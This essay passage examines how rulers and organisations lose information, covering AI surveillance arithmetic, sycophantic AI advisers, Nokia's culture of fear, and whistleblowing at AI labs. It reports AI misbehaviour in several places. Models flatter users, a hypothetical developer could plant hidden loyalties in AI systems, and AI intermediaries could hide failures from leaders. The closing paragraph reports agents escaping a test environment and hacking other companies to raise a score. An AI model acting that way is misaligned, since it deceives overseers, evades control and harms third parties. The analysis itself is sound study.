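Automated censorship may be quite good at collecting that kind of material. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, studied a censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company had developed and sold. They compared its decisions with those of human censors and tested how it handled disguised keywords, calls for collective action and other political threats. It differed notably from the human censors, and its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. A system that misjudges many individual posts could therefore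 still help the state learn who is discontented.

### Ten threats in a million

Using such profiles to pick out future rebels creates another problem, which Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. If a system gives everyone a risk score, somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. If the cutoff is too low, the police harass harmless people (false positives), who may become enemies as a result, and if it is too high, they ignore real threats (false negatives).

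Because real threats are so rare, false positives far outnumber them. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, only 10 people in a million are real threats. A system that classifies both threats and harmless people correctly 99 per cent of the time will catch nearly all of the 10. But it will also flag 1 per cent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a threat.

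More processing power can change this if it makes the system more accurate, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of it can. The table uses the same million people and the same 99 per cent chance of catching a threat, and varies only how often the system is right about harmless people.

| Accuracy on harmless people | Harmless people flagged | Threats caught | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
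|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

In the last row, the police would be right about half the time, which would be accurate enough for most secret police forces. The choice of cutoff would still matter, but much less.

A regime could also reduce false alarms in stages. If a second program, also 99 per cent accurate but with mistakes independent of the first's, re-examined everyone on the first list, the false alarms would fall from 10,000 to 100, and the two programs together would still catch 98 per cent of the threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human reviewers to become a bottleneck, but AI could do much of the reviewing. Even the original list of 10,000 would let the police watch one person in a hundred instead of everybody.

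A real system might not reach 99.999 per cent. Two programs that rely on the same phone records will tend to make the same mistakes, and neither can detect a plotter who behaves exactly like his neighbours. The regime may not even know how accurate its system is. If the police arrest everyone on the list and extract confessions, every alarm will look correct. Harari describes an error that was easier to discover. In October 2017 Israeli security forces arrested a Palestinian labourer after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "hurt them", and they released him once they realised the mistake.

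The rarity of rebels matters little if a ruler only wants to know how popular he is. If a third of the population is discontented, a system with 99 per cent accuracy will be right about 98 per cent of the people it labels discontented. But that accuracy is hard to reach when discontented people are trying to look contented.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's other objections are stronger, because they don't depend on the arithmetic. Once people learn that certain words or journeys attract attention, they switch to code, leave their phones at home or move to private conversations. In November 2022 Chinese protesters against the zero-COVID policy held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. A more capable AI can adjust to such changes faster, and may learn to treat a phone left at home as suspicious, but protesters can then change their behaviour again.

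But people who evade surveillance by staying off the phone and speaking in code will struggle to recruit strangers. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, and gives the monitoring of Uyghurs in Xinjiang as the leading example. Surveillance can therefore make a ruler safer by keeping his opponents apart, even if he learns less about them because they hide.

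Officials also adapt. They may suppress alerts when the leadership wants stability and inflate them when it wants vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems have reasons to exaggerate how well the systems work. Better AI can detect some of this distortion by comparing records, as Zero Trust did, but it is less useful when the people distorting the information also control the system.

During the pandemic, China's health code app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could decide whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people got red codes and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, when a banking scandal in Henan province led depositors to plan protests, local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling. More accurate software would not have prevented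 this, since the officials already knew that the depositors were not a health risk. Anyone who relied on the codes to track the disease would have been misled.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think that grievances over the codes helped cause the protests of November 2022. They probably did, but people were also angry about the lockdowns themselves, and would have hated them whatever software was used. The codes are better evidence of manipulation by officials than of the calibration dilemma, since they recorded where people had been and whom they might have infected, and were not designed to predict rebellion.

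Even good predictions don't stop a protest on their own. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that the police and soldiers who are supposed to act on them can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, which may have killed more than thirty thousand people. Its men were willing to shoot, so it survived even though it had not won people over or scared them into staying at home.

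### The engineers as courtiers

Gunitsky and Schneier argue that a ruler who automates his officials' work will come to depend on a much smaller group of engineers who build and run the systems, and whose work he can't evaluate. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. The engineers would decide which threats the system flags and how it presents them. During a coup, they could delay alerts by a few hours, and the ruler might never find out why.

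The Russian government already treats such people as hard to replace. When IT specialists began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages. These offers are evidence that the specialists are scarce, but not that they are disloyal, and the coup Gunitsky and Schneier describe is hypothetical.

A regime can try to monitor its engineers. Since March 2022, China has required large platforms to file details of influential recommendation algorithms with the government, and major changes can trigger a security review. But the reviewers also need technical knowledge, so the ruler depends on them as well as on the engineers.

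Most autocracies would also have to rent the best systems from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the Emirates' giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut them off for all customers until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler who relied on either model would suddenly have lost access to it.

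This objection assumes that AI systems will keep needing engineers. Gunitsky expects they will for the foreseeable future, but mentions that a prominent AI researcher told him they would soon be fully autonomous. If the researcher is right, the objection is much weaker. Fewer people could delay an alert from a system that maintains and retrains itself, and an AI could explain its workings to the ruler in terms he understands.

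The ruler would still have to trust whoever trained the system. Forethought worries that the head of an AI company could order AI workers to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors. No human engineer would need to know, so the developer might avoid the risk that accomplices pose to a vizier who plans to betray his ruler.

Auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. A dictator could do the same and compare their answers, much as he might play rival intelligence services off against each other. This would work less well if one supplier were far ahead, because its rivals might lack the skill to find what it had hidden. More autonomous AI therefore frees a dictator from the courtiers who operate it more easily than from the people who built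 it.

### AI as an adviser

Even an AI with no hidden loyalty might tell the ruler what he wants to hear. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than the person it advises and aims both to be accurate and to make that person feel better off. The AI therefore slants its advice towards what that person would like to believe. The model is about political advice to individuals in general, so applying it to rulers is an inference.

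In the model, even users who expect flattery can't fully correct for it, because the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts. If an AI always overstated the chance of winning a war by 20 percentage points, a ruler who knew this could subtract 20. But if it calls the prospects "promising" whether the true chance is 50 or 80 per cent, he can't tell which is true, even if he knows it is flattering him. Users who don't expect flattery do worse, because they take it for information.

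The tilt does the most harm when a user's hopes and expectations differ, as when a ruler wants a war but suspects it will go badly. Honest advice could do the most good then. Better-informed users also get more informative and less tilted advice. If this also holds for rulers, one whose ministers and subjects already keep him poorly informed would get worse advice from AI than one with good sources.

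AI models do flatter people. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven leading models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. These were ordinary people asking about personal matters, and nobody has tested whether heads of state respond the same way. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the Chinese army's newspaper nevertheless called for action against models that cater to their users' preferences and even endorse blatant errors.

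A ruler has some defences against a flattering AI that he lacks against a flattering minister. He can ask it the same question about a war many times, sometimes posing as a supporter and sometimes as an opponent, and see whether the answer changes. Egorov and Sonin propose a similar test, which varies what users say they want and believe. An AI also has no career to protect, so its developers could train it to be blunt. But if the ruler punishes people for bad news, the developers may prefer to protect their own careers by giving him a model that doesn't report any.

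## Organisations that punish bad news, and the analogy with AI companies

Many employees avoid telling a manager that a project is late, even though nobody goes to prison for it. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) called the widespread withholding of information about problems by an organisation's members "organisational silence". It has the same cause as the silence of a dictator's officials, because the person who reports bad news suffers for it while most of the benefit goes to others.

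In *Sounds of Silence*, employees say they keep quiet because they expect to suffer for speaking up and because they don't think it would change anything. The second reason is also why Bulgarians stopped writing letters of complaint, and a boss can't remove it just by becoming less frightening. In a survey of 845 line managers, only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. Surveys like this show that people feel unable to speak, but they don't measure how much bosses fail to learn as a result.

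### What a count of errors measures

In 1996 the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson published a study of eight hospital units. She had expected better-led units to make fewer mistakes with drugs, but as Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* recounts, the units that rated their nurse managers most highly had the most recorded errors. Investigators had spent six months looking for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days and had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the nurse manager coached the staff.

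Edmondson concluded that nurses with good managers were more willing to report errors, and the way the errors came to light supports this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because someone had volunteered them, but 0.31 for errors that also showed up in the charts, which could easily be chance in a sample of eight units. Harmful drug reactions that were nobody's fault had no relationship with leadership. Nurses had no reason to hide these reactions, so they serve as a check, much as Fidel Castro did in the Russian surveys. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the staff survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking matched the error rates closely for all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial".

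Edmondson could not tell whether the open units really made more errors or fewer. Some later results differ from hers. In the review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, four of six studies linked better safety attitudes with fewer medication errors, though some of them relied on nurses' own accounts. Both results are possible, because a good manager may prevent errors and also get more of the remaining ones reported.

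Suppose one hospital unit makes 20 errors and reports 80 per cent of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20 per cent. The first reports 16 errors and the second reports 8, so the more dangerous unit looks twice as safe. If the first unit's count later falls to 8, it may be making fewer errors, or its nurses may be more afraid to report them.

The best way to tell whether fewer reports mean fewer errors is to look for errors without relying on people to report them, for instance by checking a random sample of patients' charts every month. If reports fall but the checks find as many errors as before, people are reporting fewer of them. Deaths are harder to hide than near misses, so a drop in reported near misses without a drop in deaths also suggests that people are reporting less. So does a growing gap between what people say anonymously and what they will put their names to.

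### Fear at Nokia

Nokia's top managers relied on reports about their software that they couldn't check. The company's share of world smartphone sales fell from about half in 2007 to about a third in 2010, and by then it still had not matched Apple's iPhone. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) drew on 76 interviews with managers, engineers and outside experts to explain why.

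The top managers had good specifications for the iPhone about a year before its launch, and the chief executive brought up touch screens at meeting after meeting. But they didn't know how far behind their own software was. One of them recalled that products came out one or two years late, though people always talked as if they were a month or two from being ready. Because a release always seemed so close, nobody started the bigger repairs that would have taken six months.

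Middle managers knew about the delays and were afraid to report them. Several described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their colleagues. A software manager who refused to promise the impossible lost some of his responsibilities, because someone else would always promise it. Another interviewee remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the data points on a chart before he showed it to senior executives. Units that expected to miss a deadline would wait for another unit to admit to a delay, then ask for an extra six weeks themselves. This resembles Kuran's account of a quiet population, in which everyone waits for someone else to speak.

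Fear alone was probably not enough to keep the top managers uninformed. None of them had real expertise in software, so they couldn't tell from a prototype how much work remained. Vuori and Huy contrast them with Steve Jobs, who also frightened his staff at Apple but knew the technology too well for them to mislead him. The comparison is speculative, but it fits the story of Li Keqiang, who distrusted his officials' growth figures and looked at electricity consumption instead.

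Even managers with the courage to speak up could be sidelined, as happened to one software leader who was blunt with his superiors. He had earned millions of euros at Nokia and no longer needed the job.

These interviews all took place after Nokia's fall, when middle managers had reason to blame frightening bosses and the bosses had reason to blame misleading reports. Still, both groups gave much the same account, and the same fear appears in notes and reports written at the time. A bigger weakness is that Nokia is a single company, chosen because it failed. Its old operating system was so hard to modernise that honest reports might only have helped Nokia give up sooner.

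### Chief executives who hear the bad news and ignore it

A leader can also receive honest reports and do nothing about them. For *Set up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern surveyed the chief executives of large American companies in 2001, along with the managers and directors who might have flattered them. They then followed 451 of the chief executives over the next few years. On average, each potential flatterer had exaggerated a compliment about the chief executive's strategic insight between three and four times in the past year, and had feigned full agreement about as often.

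The more flattery chief executives received, the more they overrated their own judgement relative to their peers' assessment of it. When their companies did badly, overconfident executives were less likely to change strategy, and the poor results tended to continue. In companies already struggling, a chief executive who received one standard deviation more flattery than average was eventually 64 per cent more likely to be dismissed.

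Park and colleagues found that flattered chief executives heard about poor performance, new competitors and similar problems from their own colleagues as often as other chief executives did. Most of the flatterers did not work for the executives they flattered. The damage seems to come from how a flattered leader explains a bad result. If he is sure that his strategy is sound, he will blame the economy or the people carrying out the strategy.

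This was not an experiment, so some other trait might both attract flattery and make a person stubborn. The results held when the researchers controlled for a measure of narcissism, the most obvious such trait. If flattery does make people stubborn, a dictator with perfect information could still make the mistakes of an ignorant one, and better information from AI or braver officials would not fix that.

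### Speaking up at AI companies

Staff at an AI company can see a dangerous flaw in a new model months before any customer does, so it matters a great deal whether they report it and to whom. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his equity was worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. When the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the threat to people's equity, although reporters found his signature on company documents that allowed it.

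In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and they asked for anonymous ways to reach boards, regulators and independent experts. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group gave few details of any danger. Outsiders could not tell whether the agreements had silenced the signatories or they had little to reveal.

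The law has since given such people more protection. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to their managers, the state's attorney general or the federal authorities. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and keep the people who use it informed. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers illegal conduct. The act also counts a danger as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage.

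The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. In the United States, senators introduced a national AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it when SB 53 took effect.

An open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", seems to count against the comparison between AI companies and dictatorships. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of the leading companies signed it on the first day. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Officials who feared their ruler would be unlikely to ask publicly for the means to slow down the ruler's most important project.

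But their bosses agreed with them. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a statement in which OpenAI accepted that the world may one day need to pace AI. Signing a letter that the chief executive has signed takes little courage, so we can't tell from the number of names how many would have signed without him. The letter is good evidence that staff at these companies can discuss the dangers of AI in general. A harder test would be an employee who reports, a week before launch, that the company's new model is unsafe.

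### The "Chancellor Trap"

That employee's warning might also get lost without anyone intending to suppress it. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that when AI systems sit between leaders and daily operations, failures can become less visible without becoming rarer. The AI chooses which documents a leader sees, summarises them and drafts a decision. A busy leader approves the fluent draft because that takes seconds, while checking it means going back to the original records. He keeps the formal right to decide, but the real choices are made earlier, in the selection and drafting, and he never learns of problems that the system leaves out or plays down.

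Niu takes the idea from imperial China. Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented the emperor with a deer, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. After the middle of the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor gained power by deciding which ones he read first. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to rule alone. The paperwork was too much for one man, so secretaries began to attach a draft reply to each document, and later emperors mostly approved these drafts.

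The Ming case is the closest to a modern office, because it does not depend on the secretaries being dishonest. The deer story is a weaker parallel. Niu compares Zhao Gao's test with the training that teaches AI models to agree with their users, but the officials at court knew they were lying, and Zhao Gao used the test to find out who would refuse. These stories can show how an intermediary might come to control a ruler, but they are not evidence that AI has this effect.

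Niu's own evidence is separate from the history and quite thin, with 80 observations from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country's score on a United Nations index of online public services rose, the country was less likely to have any AI failure listed in a public database the following year. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a drop of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. The main estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A second version is, but it relies on only six countries. When a country did have failures listed, its score had no clear relation to how many.

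Even a firm result would have been hard to interpret. Niu concedes that countries with fewer reported failures may simply be safer, just as a hospital that reports few errors may in fact make few. The index also does not measure whether AI stands between leaders and their staff, since a country can put its tax forms online without AI. And the database includes the failures of private companies, which a government website would do little to hide.

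Niu also cites Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients who often didn't owe it. The scheme ran for years before the government abandoned it, but it was an ordinary case of officials withholding bad news. A royal commission found that the cabinet had approved it without being told that government lawyers thought it needed new legislation.

AI could just as well have the opposite effect. Nokia's top managers would have benefited from a system that could analyse the code and show that the schedule was impossible. Whether an AI informs a leader or keeps him uninformed depends largely on whether anyone can check what it leaves out. Niu proposes that such systems keep a record of the documents they found but did not use. Another proposal is a safety team that can block a release and doesn't report to the people building the product. An outsider could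 then ask how often the team had blocked one.

### Where a company differs from a dictatorship

Wintrobe's conclusion that a feared ruler becomes less secure doesn't carry over well to companies. A chief executive has no crowds to fear or troops to call out, and unhappy customers don't need to pretend to be happy, because they can buy from someone else. The loyalty-competence trade-off is weaker too. A chief executive may worry that an able deputy will replace him, but if that happens he will probably leave with a payoff, whereas Egorov and Sonin's ruler may be killed, so he has less reason to surround himself with mediocre people.

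A company also has a board, which can act before things go badly wrong. Vuori and Huy's later research, described in *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), found that Nokia's board changed how top managers talked to it and pushed them to look at data that contradicted their instincts. But a board's power has limits. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and he returned within days. Many of them may have admired him, but they also owned equity that his departure put at risk, so the letter is no more reliable as evidence of their private opinions than a crowd cheering a dictator.

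AI researchers who resign have far more places to go than Nokia's managers had in Finland, which should make them bolder. But a resignation tells the leadership little if the person leaving can't say why, which is why OpenAI's exit agreements were so harmful. Equity also works like the premium Wintrobe's dictator pays his supporters. And if the worried employees are the ones who leave, the chief executive will hear less disagreement every year, even without punishing anyone.

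A leader can be badly misinformed even when the punishment for bad news is much milder than prison. Edmondson's nurses feared a manager's disapproval, and Nokia's managers feared being shouted at or passed over, which was enough to keep many of them quiet. More severe punishment presumably makes people withhold even more.

Employees can go to courts and regulators that their boss doesn't control, an option few dictatorships allow. Courts and regulators can also demand documents, but they still need someone to tell them where to look, so they depend partly on the same frightened employees.

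Rivals and customers supply information that no subordinate can falsify, but it may come late. Nokia's old phones still sold in huge numbers while its software fell behind, and the sales figures reassured people who should have been worried. The market is also better at judging products than at spotting dangers inside a laboratory. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Those companies could have raised the alarm, but if OpenAI's staff had stopped the agents before they reached the internet, no outsider would have noticed, and the company's leaders would have depended on their own employees to tell them.
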